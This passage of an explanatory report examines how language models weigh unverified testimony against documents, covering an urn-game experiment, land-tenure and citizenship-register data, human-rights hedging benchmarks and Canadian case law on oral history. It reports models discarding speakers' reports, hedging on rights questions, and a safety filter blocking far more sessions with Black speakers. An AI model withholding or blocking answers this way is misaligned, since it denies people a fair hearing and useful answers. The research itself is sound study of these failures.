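Chelombitko and colleagues found that asking in English worked better for Greek and Egyptian mythology, by 24 and 18 percentage points, while Finnish and Chinese mythology did slightly better in their own languages, by 6 and 7 points. They attribute this to the language of the written material, since English-language scholarship dominates the study of ancient Egypt but Finns document Finnish mythology largely in Finnish. If they are right, the best language for a question about a Bengali custom is whichever one people have written about it in, and many village customs will not have been written about in either Bengali or English. Asking in both languages and accepting a correct answer from either recovered 8 percentage points more of the names than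 the better language alone, but a user who doesn't already know the answer would still have to choose between the two replies.

If models have learned the names but suppress them, more training text will do little, so Chelombitko and colleagues recommend working on the output instead, for example through retrieval. If the names are merely hard to recall because they were rare in training, more text should also help. Retrieval is a reasonable choice under either explanation, as long as someone has written the knowledge down. All ten traditions in this test have a large written record. The researchers left out sub-Saharan African, Native American, Polynesian, Australian and Arctic Indigenous traditions, many of which rely far more on word of mouth.

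## An experiment on whose unverified report is ignored

Putting an account in the prompt helps only if the model gives it some weight. When the account is one person's word and nobody can check it, that weight depends on how far the model trusts the speaker. In October 2026, Arnold and colleagues tested this with a guessing game about two urns. Some models often ignored a report, and how often they did so depended on how the prompt described the speaker.

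### What a report is worth

One urn holds mostly red chips and the other mostly blue. The model sees one chip drawn from one of the urns. It then reads that another participant drew a chip from the same urn and says that it was, for example, red. The model estimates how reliable the report is and how likely each urn is to be the one the chips came from.

Let p be the share of red chips in the red urn and of blue chips in the blue urn, and let q be the probability that the report is true. If the red urn is in play, the participant can report red either by drawing red and reporting it correctly or by drawing blue and misreporting it. Comparing the probability of a red report under each urn gives the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule, and its natural logarithm is the weight of the report in log-odds:

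**weight = ln [ (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)) / ((1 − p)q + p(1 − q)) ]**

With p = 0.8 and q = 0.8, this is ln(0.68 / 0.32), or about 0.75. For a chip that the model sees directly, the value is ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. So a report from someone who is right four times in five counts a little over half as much as seeing the chip.

If q is 0.5, the top and bottom of the fraction are equal, so the weight is zero. In the table, the urns are equally likely at the start and the model's own chip is red.

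| Reliability the model assigns (q) | Weight of the report | Probability of the red urn if the report says red | If the report says blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1.39 | 94% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 89% | 65% |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 84% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 80% | 80% |

An answer of 0.5 may look neutral, but it has the same effect as deleting the report from the prompt.

### Ten configurations and 22 descriptions

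The researchers used six models, four of them at both low and high reasoning effort, for a total of ten configurations. Two were OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Terra, which *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced as the cheapest and the middle of the three models in their series. The others were Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5, Opus 5 and Fable 5.1. Opus 5 dates from July 2026, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and both companies have released newer models since.

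The prompt gave the speaker one of 22 descriptions. Some were trivial, such as being tall or left-handed, and others named a race or nationality. Eight, such as "a Black male professor", combined race, gender and status. Each configuration played 30 sessions per description, for a total of 6,600 sessions in English. The urns, chips and reports were the same for every description, so only the description could explain a systematic difference between speakers. The four OpenAI configurations also played 2,760 sessions in Spanish.

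Many answers put the reliability at exactly 0.5, but in every configuration at most 1.4% of sessions gave a figure between 0.5 and 0.6. Arnold and colleagues therefore treat 0.5 as a separate decision to set the report aside, because if it were the lowest degree of trust, there should also be plenty of answers at 0.55. Their prompt had defined 0.5 as "no information", which might have suggested the answer, so they removed the definition and ran the test again. Fewer sessions ended at 0.5, but answers just above it were still rare, and the difference between Black and white speakers remained.

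### Who was set aside

These figures compare five descriptions of Black speakers with five of white speakers, using 150 sessions per group in each configuration. Trust is the average reliability across the sessions in which the model assessed the report.

| Model and reasoning effort | Set aside, Black speakers | Set aside, white speakers | Trust, Black speakers | Trust, white speakers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
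| GPT-5.6 Luna, low | 34% | 13% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high | 46% | 9% | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low | 35% | 47% | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high | 30% | 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% | 73% | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low | 15% | 13% | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high | 39% | 29% | 0.78 | 0.76 |
| Claude Opus 5, low | 0% | 0% | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Claude Opus 5, high | 0% | 0% | 0.91 | 0.86 |

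The large racial gap appears mostly in Luna. Terra set aside white speakers' reports slightly more often, Haiku and Sonnet showed no significant difference, and Opus assessed every report. Fable 5.1 is missing from the table because a safety filter blocked 54% of its sessions before it answered. The filter blocked 66% of sessions with a Black speaker and 41% of those with a white speaker.

When Luna did assess a Black speaker's report, it trusted the report slightly more than a white speaker's. That makes the result an awkward fit for testimonial injustice, which requires prejudice against the speaker, although the speaker loses the hearing all the same. The researchers measure the loss like this:

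**reliability lost = share of reports set aside × (trust when assessed − 0.5)**

For Luna at high effort, the loss is 0.46 × 0.35, or about 0.16, for Black speakers and 0.09 × 0.31, or about 0.03, for white speakers. An auditor who compared only average trust over all sessions would find a smaller gap, 0.69 against 0.78, because the extra trust in the assessed reports offsets part of the loss. For the two male professors, it offset the whole difference. Luna set the Black professor aside in 27% of sessions (8 of 30) and the white professor in 10% (3 of 30), yet trust averaged 0.77 for both. With so few sessions, the example illustrates the arithmetic but is weak evidence of a difference between the professors.

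Arnold and colleagues also conclude that models set reports aside more often when they reason more. Their totals support this only for Sonnet 5, where the rate rose from 8% to 23%. Terra's rate fell from 39% to 33%. Luna's overall rate hardly changed (31% and 30%), but its difference between Black and white speakers grew.

The models' explanations are a poor guide to these results. The most common explanation was that the model had no track record for the participant. Luna gave this kind of reason for assigning 0.5 to a Black professor, and Opus gave one for assigning 0.9 to a white participant.

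### "Indigenous" and "indígena"

The most troubling result for community testimony is that Luna at high effort set aside speakers described only as "Indigenous" in 67% of sessions, more often than for any other description that gave only a race or nationality. That is about 20 sessions out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 50% to 80%. Some of the effect may have nothing to do with Indigenous people, since models also set speakers aside more often when they were described as "tall" or "left-handed" than when they were not described at all.

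Luna's explanations, though, cited identity in only 3% of cases for "Indigenous", compared with 65% for "Black". In Spanish, the OpenAI models cited identity in 37% of the cases where they set aside a speaker described as "indígena" and in 70% for "afrodescendiente", but never for "negro", the ordinary Spanish translation of "Black". The models seem to have learned to treat certain words as sensitive, rather than the groups those words name. A search of Luna's English explanations for signs of bias would find many about Black speakers and almost none about Indigenous ones, even though Luna set aside the speaker described as "Indigenous" about two times in three.

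### Why careful instructions made things worse

A developer who noticed the problem might tell the model to be careful. The researchers tested this on Luna at low effort by adding the sentence "Their reports are not always accurate." That is true, and it should make a sensible listener trust the speaker a little less. When Luna still assessed the report, its trust fell only a little, from 0.83 to 0.77. But it ignored 72% of Black speakers' reports, up from 34%, and 37% of white speakers' reports, up from 13%.

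With p = 0.8, the lower trust alone would cut the weight of a report by about a fifth. If trust was the same for both groups, the extra ignored reports raise the average cut to about two-fifths for white speakers and two-thirds for Black speakers.

A second instruction told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the speaker like any other participant. Luna then set aside 63% to 93% of the reports from each group, including speakers with no description. The developer wanted to change how the model assessed speakers, but both instructions seem to have affected whether it assessed them at all.

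Arnold and colleagues blame post-training that trains models not to judge people by race. They tested only finished models, so they can't show that this training is the cause, but earlier work makes it plausible. In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) found that 32 of the 37 fairness tests for language models they reviewed gave higher scores for treating all groups alike. Equal treatment is wrong when the difference matters, as when a shop with a no-headwear rule must make an exception for a hijab but not for a baseball cap. They also found that instructions meant to reduce bias could make models worse at distinguishing such cases. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) reports that post-training almost eliminated agreement with openly racist associations but increased bias in indirect word-association tests, because the models became less likely to process a prompt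 as being about race.

Refusing can be the right response when a request attacks a group. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, asked three older models to write things such as an essay on why Canadians shouldn't hold important jobs in technology firms, and found that refusal rates varied with the group under attack. Refusing such a request protects the group, but refusing in the urn game discards information that a member of the group has offered.

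### Scoring trust against outcomes

Changing the game worked better than changing the instructions. In the new version, the same speaker made twelve reports, and the program scored the model's stated reliability after each one:

**score = 1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²**

The outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. The speakers' true reliability was 0.8. A model that always answers 0.8 therefore scores 0.84 on average, and one that always answers 0.5 scores 0.75.

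Scoring the models without telling them whether the reports were true mostly did harm. Luna at low effort set aside 97% to 100% of speakers in the first round and stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. This may be because an answer of 0.5 scores exactly 0.75 whatever the outcome, which makes it the safe choice. Sonnet and Terra also set most speakers aside. Haiku improved, and Opus didn't change.

The results were much better when the program also revealed the speaker's chip after each round. Luna began at about 0.51 and reached 0.76, and its answers followed a standard formula called Laplace's rule of succession:

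**estimated reliability = (true reports + 1) / (all reports + 2)**

Before any report, the formula gives one half. After eleven reports, of which 8.8 are true on average, it gives 9.8 / 13, or about 0.75. The formula does not include the speaker's race, and the model credited Black and white speakers equally when their records were the same. By the last rounds, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 in four of the five configurations tested, according to the paper's abstract, or in all five, according to its results section.

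Although treatment was equal at the end, the two OpenAI models and Sonnet ignored 80% to 100% of speakers in the first round, whatever their race. Opus instead started high, at 0.90 for Black speakers and 0.82 for white ones, and lowered both figures as false reports came in. Opus's approach is much better for a witness who will speak only once, since that witness has only the first round.

### From coloured chips to community testimony

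The study varied who was speaking but never compared an oral account with a written one, so it can't show that models prefer documents. It does suggest how a document could prevail without such a preference. If a model assigns a probability of 0.5 to a herder's statement about a pasture and then reads the registry entry, the registry entry alone determines its answer.

The game may also exaggerate how often this happens. It required the model to put a number on a person's reliability, which few users ask for, and the speakers weakened their own reports by saying they weren't sure how much their chip revealed. Jhang's experiment asked only how likely a claim was, and newer models gave a sentence that "someone said" most of the weight they gave the same sentence without a speaker. They mainly discounted hearsay against the claim. For GPT-6.1 Sol, hearsay in favour of a claim moved the probability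 about 10% less than it would without a speaker, and hearsay against it about 33% less. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same pattern, although Jhang noticed it only afterwards and did not test it statistically. If the pattern holds up, a villager's word will count for less when it contradicts a claim the model already rates as likely.

Some models have the opposite fault and believe uninformative reports. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) gave small open models four-choice questions with a hint that a professor, a friend or the user's dog favoured one answer. All three kinds of hint moved the answers, and the friend's had about the same effect as the dog's. Two of the models also shifted their answers towards hints from a predictor that the prompt described as right 25% of the time, no better than random guessing. Such a hint has a likelihood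 ratio of 1 and should change nothing. These models have only two or three billion parameters, so the results are weak evidence about Luna or Opus, but a developer who told every model to believe witnesses more would make this fault worse.

Revealed outcomes are the hardest part of the experiment to transfer. The program could show the model each chip, but nobody can show it who cleared a field in 1890. A speaker's record on matters that someone can check could still help, if the model applies it to matters that nobody can check. Guan tested this with the two river forecasters in an invented village. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster 13 to 25 points more credit on other questions about the river, such as whether a ford had become shallower since the bridge was built. Llama 3.3 gave him no extra credit on these questions, although it did trust his new forecasts more.

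How the speaker explained his success also mattered. When the better forecaster said he relied on an intuitive sense of the river rather than a marked post, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 gave much less extra credit to his explanations of other village events, though his record was the same. Someone who has watched a river for sixty years may well be unable to explain how she knows what it will do.

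## Stateless peoples, unregistered people and unregistered land

More than 800 million people, about one in ten, have no official proof of identity, according to the World Bank's *Global progress in identification*. Over half are children whose births nobody registered. In sub-Saharan Africa, about 80% of adults have an ID, up from 72% in 2017. UNICEF's *Birth registration steadily increases worldwide, but 150 million children still ‘invisible’* (2024) counts 150 million unregistered children under five, or 23% of that age group. The two totals overlap because the World Bank takes its figures for children from UNICEF.

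A stateless person has no nationality under any country's law. Most of the people covered in this section do have one. An unregistered child, for example, may well be a citizen who can't prove it. Researchers also use "stateless" for nations without a country of their own, such as the Catalans, most of whom are Spanish citizens.

Lacking an ID can also keep people offline. About 41% of adults without one say they can't buy a SIM card. Someone who can't get a phone connection is unlikely to publish anything that a crawler could copy or an AI search service could cite.

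### How much land has a recorded owner

The gap is wider for land. FAO's *New global report highlights slow progress in expanding secure land tenure* (2026) estimates that only 35% of the world's land has formally documented ownership or use rights. FAO is the UN's food and agriculture agency, and it produced the underlying report with a land-rights coalition and a French research institute. Their summary, FAO, ILC and CIRAD's *The status of land tenure and governance* (2026), divides customary land like this:

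| Customary land worldwide | Area (billion hectares) | Share of all land |
|---|---|---|
| Documented ownership | 1.0 | 8% |
| Designated use rights only | 1.7 | 13% |
| No government recognition | 2.7 | 21% |
| All customary land (figures rounded) | 5.5 | 42% |

In sub-Saharan Africa, communities hold 73% of the land by custom, and governments formally recognise 1% as customary. If both figures are shares of all land, about one customary hectare in 73 has recognition. Suppose that a customary claim has a 50% chance of being true before anyone checks for a title, and that false claims never have one. Finding no title then has a likelihood ratio of 72/73, or about 0.99, and lowers the probability that the claim is true to 49.7%. With the worldwide figures, it falls to about 45%. These numbers are rough because they use shares of land rather than shares of claims, but they suggest that the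 invented village's 5% recording rate was, if anything, high for Africa.

States legally own more than 64% of the world's land, including much of the land that communities hold by custom.

People can feel secure without papers for their land or housing. In sub-Saharan Africa, 26% of adults think it likely that they will lose some or all of their land or housing within five years, only slightly more than the 23% worldwide. FAO, ILC and CIRAD note that undocumented customary ownership can make people feel secure where individual titles are rare. In Colombia, however, 79% of people in customary communities feel insecure, compared with 32% of the whole population.

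A model would struggle to find out how many valid claims go unrecorded in a given place. A 2022 assessment of 105 countries gave them an average score of 16 out of 100 for the availability of land tenure data, and only four of the 23 African countries scored above zero. Maps are easier to find. FAO reports that 77% of known customary land appears on some map, though often only as a rough outline. A search for titles alone would miss these maps, which are decent evidence that a community claims the land.

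### Why African states called used land empty

Land in Africa is unregistered partly because of government decisions, according to the history that Dries summarises. Colonial governments marked out permanent, exclusive property for European settlers and plantations, but left most Africans under customary tenure administered by government-appointed chiefs. Many independent states kept this division and claimed ownership of all unregistered land. The political scientist Catherine Boone argues that these states had a reason to leave it unregistered, because they could give land of ambiguous status to their supporters.

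If Boone is right, the state benefits from the missing record and helped keep it missing. The lack of a title is then evidence about government policy, but hardly any evidence about who farmed the land.

In the 1970s and 1980s, a Tanzanian state corporation drove tens of thousands of Barabaig herders off the Basotu Plains to grow wheat. The Barabaig moved their animals from pasture to pasture, so much of the land had no one on it at any given time, and the government classified it as "unoccupied". In the 2000s, Ethiopia leased out large areas of Gambella after redefining the ancestral commons of the Anuak and Nuer as land belonging to no one. A model could easily repeat the word "unoccupied" from a government file as a fact about whether people lived there, when it was a legal category the government had chosen.

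Dries's own study covers 1,391 large land deals in 38 African countries between 1997 and 2025. It compares places where the investor went ahead with places where the deal collapsed for reasons on the investor's side. Completed deals added about 1.48 protests or riots per location each year, compared with an earlier average of 0.94. The increase was largest where domestic investors took community or state land to grow food crops.

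People rarely protest over land that nobody uses, so the protests are indirect evidence that much of the "empty" land had users. They don't show who held which field, and some protesters may have objected to corruption or lost jobs instead.

The study also gives a reason not to replace the registry's record with the chief's account. Chiefs sometimes helped to arrange these transfers, and people living near completed deals came to trust traditional leaders less. A model that relies only on the chief's account of who holds a pasture may repeat the version that suits the investor. The herders' account is separate evidence, as is that of the women who farm there. Women are less likely than men to have secure land rights in 43 of the 49 countries with data.

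### Assam's register of citizens

The Indian state of Assam used documents to decide who belonged in the country when it updated its National Register of Citizens under the supervision of India's Supreme Court. Assam borders Bangladesh, and arguments about migration have dominated its politics for decades. Applicants had to show that they or an ancestor had lived in India on or before 24 March 1971, just before Bangladesh's war of independence. Accepted documents included the 1951 register, old electoral rolls and land records. Anyone relying on an ancestor also needed a document to prove the relationship.

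The register's officials published these totals:

| | Draft, July 2018 | Final list, August 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 32,991,384 | 33,027,661 |
| Included | 28,983,677 | 31,121,004 |
| Left out | 4,007,707 | 1,906,657 |
| Share left out | 12.1% | 5.8% |

At least 2.1 million (52%) of the people missing from the draft register were on the final list a year later. Judging by the final list, anyone who had treated absence from the draft as proof of being a foreigner would have been wrong in most cases.

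The final list could also have left out more citizens than foreigners, even with a low error rate. Suppose that everyone on it was a citizen, and that 4% of all the citizens who applied had no acceptable papers. The number of citizens left out would be:

**31.12 million × 0.04 / 0.96 ≈ 1.30 million**

That is 68% of all the people left out. The 4% is invented, and nobody knows the true figure. Assam's government has complained of the opposite error, saying that many migrants were included because of forged papers, and has asked for a recheck. Both complaints may be right. A missing document is no stronger evidence against a claim just because forgery makes the documents people do have less reliable.

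The hardest cases were often married women. Many had no birth certificate, had left school early or never gone, and had moved to their husband's village before they were old enough to vote. Their only documentary link to their fathers was a certificate from the village council secretary. Nearly three million women relied on one. In February 2017 the Gauhati High Court ruled these certificates invalid, and in December the Supreme Court allowed them again, provided that officials verified both the certificate and its contents.

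The Supreme Court gave the better answer. Villagers usually know whose daughter a woman is, and the certificate put that knowledge into writing. Its value depended on how the secretary knew, and officials could ask the secretary about that. Under the High Court's approach, many of these women would have lost the only evidence they had.

Being left off the list did not legally make someone a foreigner, because a tribunal still had to decide whether they were one. A language model that called someone an illegal migrant because it found no entry for them would therefore misstate Indian law and overstate the evidence.

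### Do models support stateless peoples' rights less?

No published experiment appears to have asked a model to judge a case like those in Assam or on the Basotu Plains. The nearest work on stateless peoples, *Hedging and Non-Affirmation* (Javed, Yanni and colleagues, 2026), put 23 questions based on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights to seven models. Each question asked whether a group should have a particular right, such as owning property. The 205 groups were the people of 194 countries in the UN General Assembly (including Palestine, an observer) and 11 peoples without a state of their own, including Kurds, Rohingya, Sahrawis, Catalans and Basques. The models were GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and the small open model Mistral 7B. Newer models have since replaced all seven.

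The expected answer was always yes. An answer counted as hedging if it included an opposing view without strongly refuting it, and as non-affirmation if it didn't amount to a yes. Two AI raters had to agree before either label applied. A simpler measure was whether the answer contained the word "yes".

No model hedged on slavery or torture. On average, models hedged most on the right to take part in elections, and they also hedged often on property, protest and displacement. They most often failed to affirm the right to return to one's country. Property and return are the rights that matter most for people who have lost land.

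Hedging depended significantly on the group in four of the seven models, but each model hedged for only a minority of groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged at least once for 28.6% of groups, GPT-4.1 for 10.7%, and the other five models for between 2.4% and 7.8%.

Javed and colleagues then asked what the affected groups had in common. They measured each association with Cramér's V, which runs from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). V was about 0.2 or higher in every model for group identity, but mostly below 0.1 and never above 0.18 for statelessness. They conclude that a group's identity matters much more than whether it has a state.

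That comparison is not quite fair to statelessness. For yes-or-no measures like these:

**V = √(χ² / number of answers)**

χ² (chi-square) measures how far the answers depart from equal treatment. With 205 groups, chance alone produces a χ² of about 204. Each model gave 4,738 answers, so V would be about 0.21 even if the model treated every group alike. With only two categories, stateless and not, chance would produce a V of about 0.015. Much of the gap between "above 0.2" and "below 0.1" therefore comes from the number of categories.

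Subtracting the part due to luck gives a better comparison. The split between stateless peoples and states is one of the ways in which the 205 groups differ, so its χ² is a portion of the total:

| Model and measure | V for the particular group | V for statelessness | Share of the non-chance variation that statelessness accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, hedging | 0.31 | 0.08 | About 12% |
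| Claude Opus 4.1, no "yes" | 0.30 | 0.13 | About 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, non-affirmation | 0.27 | 0.12 | About 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, no "yes" | 0.30 | 0.18 | About 75% |

These are the stronger results, and in several other tests the association with statelessness was close to zero. But V can be small even when the difference is large, because only 11 of the groups are stateless. If a model hedged on 5% of questions about them and 1% of questions about the other groups, V would be only 0.08.

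So statelessness matters more in some models than the published comparison suggests, but the evidence that lacking a state *causes* the weaker support is poor. The researchers chose the 11 peoples for their links to self-determination movements. A model asked whether Catalans should have the right to a nationality may start discussing independence, and the researchers acknowledge that such questions are a special case. Claude Opus 4.1 most often failed to answer yes for Catalans and Basques, on three of the 23 questions each. The Rohingya, most of whom Myanmar refuses to recognise as citizens, appear in none of the published lists of the worst-affected groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro hedged most about Cuba and Singapore, which are both states.

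A live political dispute seems a better explanation than missing papers, and one of the study's examples fits this. Asked whether people from a certain country should have the right to return to it, a model described an ethnic minority whom the government had expelled. It then listed the government's side, including that the authorities had questioned many refugees' citizenship. The country has a seat at the UN, and it disputes the papers of the people whose status is in doubt. Presenting a government's refusal to recognise people as an argument against their right to return comes close to legibility bias, though a single example can't show how often this happens.

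When "Given their history" was put before the question, the share of groups for which Gemini 2.5 Flash hedged rose from 2.9% to 21.3%, and hedging now depended on the group in all seven models. Trying to erase group identity from Mistral's internal activity made its answers worse, and the model lost knowledge of capital cities. A gentler adjustment, which only pushed the model away from the group's identity, improved the answers without that loss.

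The 23 questions covered only civil and political rights. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on 1,152 invented scenarios and found that they were more likely to accept limits on economic, social and cultural rights than on civil and political ones. A community defending its pasture may well appeal to its livelihood and culture, so a test of civil and political rights alone could miss some cases where models support such claims less strongly.

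### Advice for people whom the state doesn't protect

A model can also trust the state too much when it gives advice. *HearsayBench* (Iranmanesh, Lotfi and colleagues, 2026) includes 400 messages from fictional people who are stateless, displaced or otherwise unable to use their rights, in situations based on reports by UN agencies and Human Rights Watch. The messages never state the obstacle outright, so the model has to infer it, as it would with a real user. People from the regions concerned recognised the situation in 189 of the 200 messages they checked.

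The test covered 15 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8. An AI judge scored each answer from 1 to 5. Every model scored higher for understanding the situation than for giving advice the person could follow, by 0.81 points on average. GPT-6.1 Sol scored highest on both, at 4.41 and 4.17, but averaged only 3.08 for the safety of its advice.

Some of the safety gap may come from the scoring. The judge assessed understanding and feasibility from clues in the message, but assessed safety against the full hidden situation, which the model never saw. An answer could be sensible given the message and still lose points for a danger that was barely evident from it. Scoring safety this way is reasonable for measuring risk to the user, but harsh when comparing a model's safety with its understanding.

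Iranmanesh and colleagues describe an "authority bias" in which models treat police and courts as neutral. When a North Korean teenager asked about a suspicious device, models suggested contacting the local authorities. The paper gives examples of this bias but doesn't measure how common it is. The bias also differs from overrating documents, because a model could treat a stateless person's whole account as true and still send them to a police station where officers might detain them.

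### Asylum seekers' accounts

Asylum cases often depend on one person's word, because people who flee a government seldom carry its paperwork. *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a report by the British campaign group Open Rights Group, describes a Home Office tool that uses GPT-4 to summarize long transcripts of asylum interviews. Johari (2026) objects that such a tool rewrites testimony rather than just retrieving it, compressing a complicated account into standard prose.

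The objection is serious because caseworkers judging credibility look at details such as how the applicant knew something or why two dates differ. A summary that keeps a contradiction but drops the explanation could make an honest applicant look like a liar. Human summaries can do the same, so a useful test would compare the tool's summaries with a caseworker's, checking both against the transcript.

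The available experiments vary details other than a person's documents. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias, asks models to summarise a refugee's case file in at most 100 words and changes the applicant's name. *Digital Gatekeepers* (2025) had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 choose between would-be immigrants and compared their choices with people's. Both models penalised broken English heavily. The estimated effect was −1.87 for GPT-4, nearly six times the −0.33 for people. GPT-4 reacted more strongly than people to most traits, but its effect for a graduate degree was less than three times theirs. These models are old, and the task was choosing immigrants, not judging testimony. But if newer models also penalise broken English, that would hurt many of the people who have only their own account to offer.

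Researchers could easily test this directly by giving a model the same account of an arrest with and without a police record, set first in a country where police give prisoners paperwork and then in one where they don't. If the missing record lowered the model's confidence in the account equally in both countries, the model would be ignoring how often police in each country issue records. The same design would work for a herder's claim to land, with a title in place of the police record.

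## How courts weigh oral history against documents

Canadian judges have spent decades weighing oral history against documents in claims to Aboriginal title. To win such a claim, a people must show that it exclusively occupied the land when the Crown asserted sovereignty, which in British Columbia was 1846. Most of these peoples kept no written records at the time, and the Europeans who kept them saw only part of what happened. Judges have to publish their reasons, so anyone can check how much weight they gave each source and why.

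The first obstacle is the rule against hearsay. Hearsay is a statement made outside court that someone offers as true, although nobody can cross-examine the person who made it. Oral tradition is hearsay because the original speakers are dead. Canadian courts call it "oral history", a term they also use loosely for the personal memories of living witnesses. The people who wrote old documents are dead too, but *The Challenges of Indigenous Oral History Since Mitchell* (Potamianos, 2021) points out that Canadian law has a recognised exception for historical documents and none for oral history. A lawyer can use that exception for a fur trader's journal, but has to fit an elder's account into some other exception or show that the evidence is both necessary and reliable.

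### Delgamuukw and "equal footing"

The leading case is the Supreme Court of Canada's *Delgamuukw v. British Columbia* (1997). Hereditary chiefs of the Gitksan and Wet'suwet'en claimed 58,000 square kilometres of the province on behalf of their Houses, kin groups each with its own territory. The trial included 318 days of testimony, much of it through translators.

The chiefs offered three kinds of oral history: personal recollections, sworn statements about each House's territory, and the formal histories that the Gitksan call *adaawk* and the Wet'suwet'en call *kungax*. People perform the formal histories at important feasts, where anyone who disputes a detail can object. This gives the histories some protection against error, and often more people check them than check a clerk's entry in a title register.

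The trial judge, Allan McEachern, admitted the formal histories but gave them no independent weight. In a few cases they could confirm other evidence that people had been in the territory early on, but they could not prove who had owned or used the land. He refused to admit what the sworn statements reported from people who had died. The Supreme Court rejected his main reasons:

| Trial judge's objection | Supreme Court's answer |
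|---|---|
| The histories mix fact with belief and include myth | All oral histories do this to some degree, so none would ever have independent weight |
| Only the claimants' own communities know them | Oral histories concern particular families and places, so outsiders may never have heard them |
| They lack detail about specific land | Precise proof of life before European contact is an almost impossible burden |
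| Other people dispute the claims | Claims to Aboriginal title are almost always disputed |
| The claimants have been discussing land claims for years | A community keeps an oral history alive by discussing it |

Chief Justice Antonio Lamer held that courts must place oral history "on an equal footing" with historical documents, and must do so case by case. The Court did not decide who held the land. It ordered a new trial, partly because the chiefs had changed the form of their claim on appeal. It also upheld many of McEachern's other findings, including his refusal to accept the evidence of two anthropologists, because the judge who hears the witnesses is usually best placed to assess them.

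McEachern's view that oral history can confirm a document but has no independent weight is hard to defend even apart from the law. Evidence that can confirm a separate document must have a likelihood ratio above 1, so it should also count for something when there is no document.

Some of the Court's answers are weaker than others, though. If every oral history is vague about boundaries, McEachern's objection applies to all of them, but that doesn't make them better evidence of where a boundary lay. An *adaawk* might be good evidence that the Gitksan lived in a valley in 1846 but poor evidence of which creek divided two Houses.

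The Court also reasoned from fairness, quoting an earlier judgment that demanding written proof from people who "did not keep written records" would make their rights worthless. This is a good reason for a court to adapt its rules, but it doesn't make any particular account more likely to be true. The narrower argument, about accuracy, is that a missing record is almost no evidence against a claim where nobody kept records, as with the family's claim in the unregistered village.

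### Mitchell: neither undervalued nor strained

Four years later, the Court set a limit on the principle. On 22 March 1988, Grand Chief Michael Mitchell of the Mohawks of Akwesasne crossed from the United States into Canada with blankets, bibles, food, clothing, motor oil and a washing machine. He declared the goods but said he had a right to bring them in duty-free. Customs officers charged him $142.88. His claim depended on whether Mohawks had carried goods north across the St Lawrence River for trade before Europeans arrived.

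In *Mitchell v. M.N.R.* (2001), Chief Justice Beverley McLachlin of the Supreme Court of Canada explained when a judge may admit an oral history. It must help to prove something relevant, and the witness must be a reasonably reliable source of the people's history. A judge can still exclude the evidence if its potential for prejudice outweighs its value as proof. McLachlin warned judges against rejecting an account merely because it contains myth, lacks detail or is unknown outside the community.

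Judges decide separately how much weight to give oral history. McLachlin wrote that they must not undervalue it, but neither should they strain it "to carry more weight than it can reasonably support". The claimant still has to show that the claim is more likely true than not.

Mitchell was a good witness by these standards. He had learned his community's history from an early age, and archaeological and historical evidence confirmed what he said. The Supreme Court accepted his testimony but still rejected his claim, because hardly any of the evidence showed that Mohawks travelled north *to trade*, although it did show that they traded and that they sometimes travelled north.

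The lower courts had read too much into some of the written evidence. The appeal court relied on a history book as proof of a copper trade across what is now the border. The book said only that the copper came from the Great Lakes region, not that the Mohawks got it directly from their northern neighbours. It also described the Mohawks' long-distance trade as running east to west and their northern neighbours as enemies. McLachlin's warning about straining evidence applies to documents too.

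### How trial judges used the warning

Potamianos examined six later cases about land or treaty rights in which trial judges cited McLachlin's paragraph on strained evidence. She found that judges used *Mitchell* to exclude oral history in four of them. "Exclude" is loose, since in *Queen v Drew* (2003) the judge heard Mi'kmaq elders testify but gave their evidence no weight. The figure also can't show how often Canadian judges reject oral history, because more than 200 decisions cite *Mitchell* and Potamianos chose cases that quoted its most cautious passage. Her selection left out a major 2007 case in which the judge admitted Tsilhqot'in oral history.

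Her examples are more useful than the count. In *Drew*, the elders' memories went back only to about 1930, while the judge needed to know when the Mi'kmaq had reached Newfoundland. The judge reasonably discounted their evidence on that question, because a vivid account of hunting in the 1930s is weak evidence about the 1600s.

*Benoit v Canada* is a harder case, about whether officials negotiating Treaty 8 in 1899 had promised the Cree and Dene that they would never pay tax. An elder, Joe Willier, testified that his father's generation had told him of such a promise. The trial judge relied heavily on the elders' testimony and found the promise binding. The Federal Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 2003. It focused on Willier's answer that he had not been told he had to pay tax, and held that this could not be treated as evidence of a promised exemption. The court was right about that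 answer, since not hearing of a tax is different from hearing of a promise. But in the testimony that Potamianos quotes, Willier does say that the commissioner made the promise.

In a 2002 Ontario case about which First Nations a reserve belonged to, the judge wrote that courts should not prefer oral history to a document "if the accuracy of the documentary evidence is established". He relied on records of three land surrenders between 1908 and 1976, which he found uniform and consistent. Since 1908, the federal government had treated the same bands as the only ones with an interest in the reserve, so the later surrenders may have repeated the first decision without adding much evidence for it. An appeal court reversed the ruling on other grounds.

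### Cowichan Tribes v Canada

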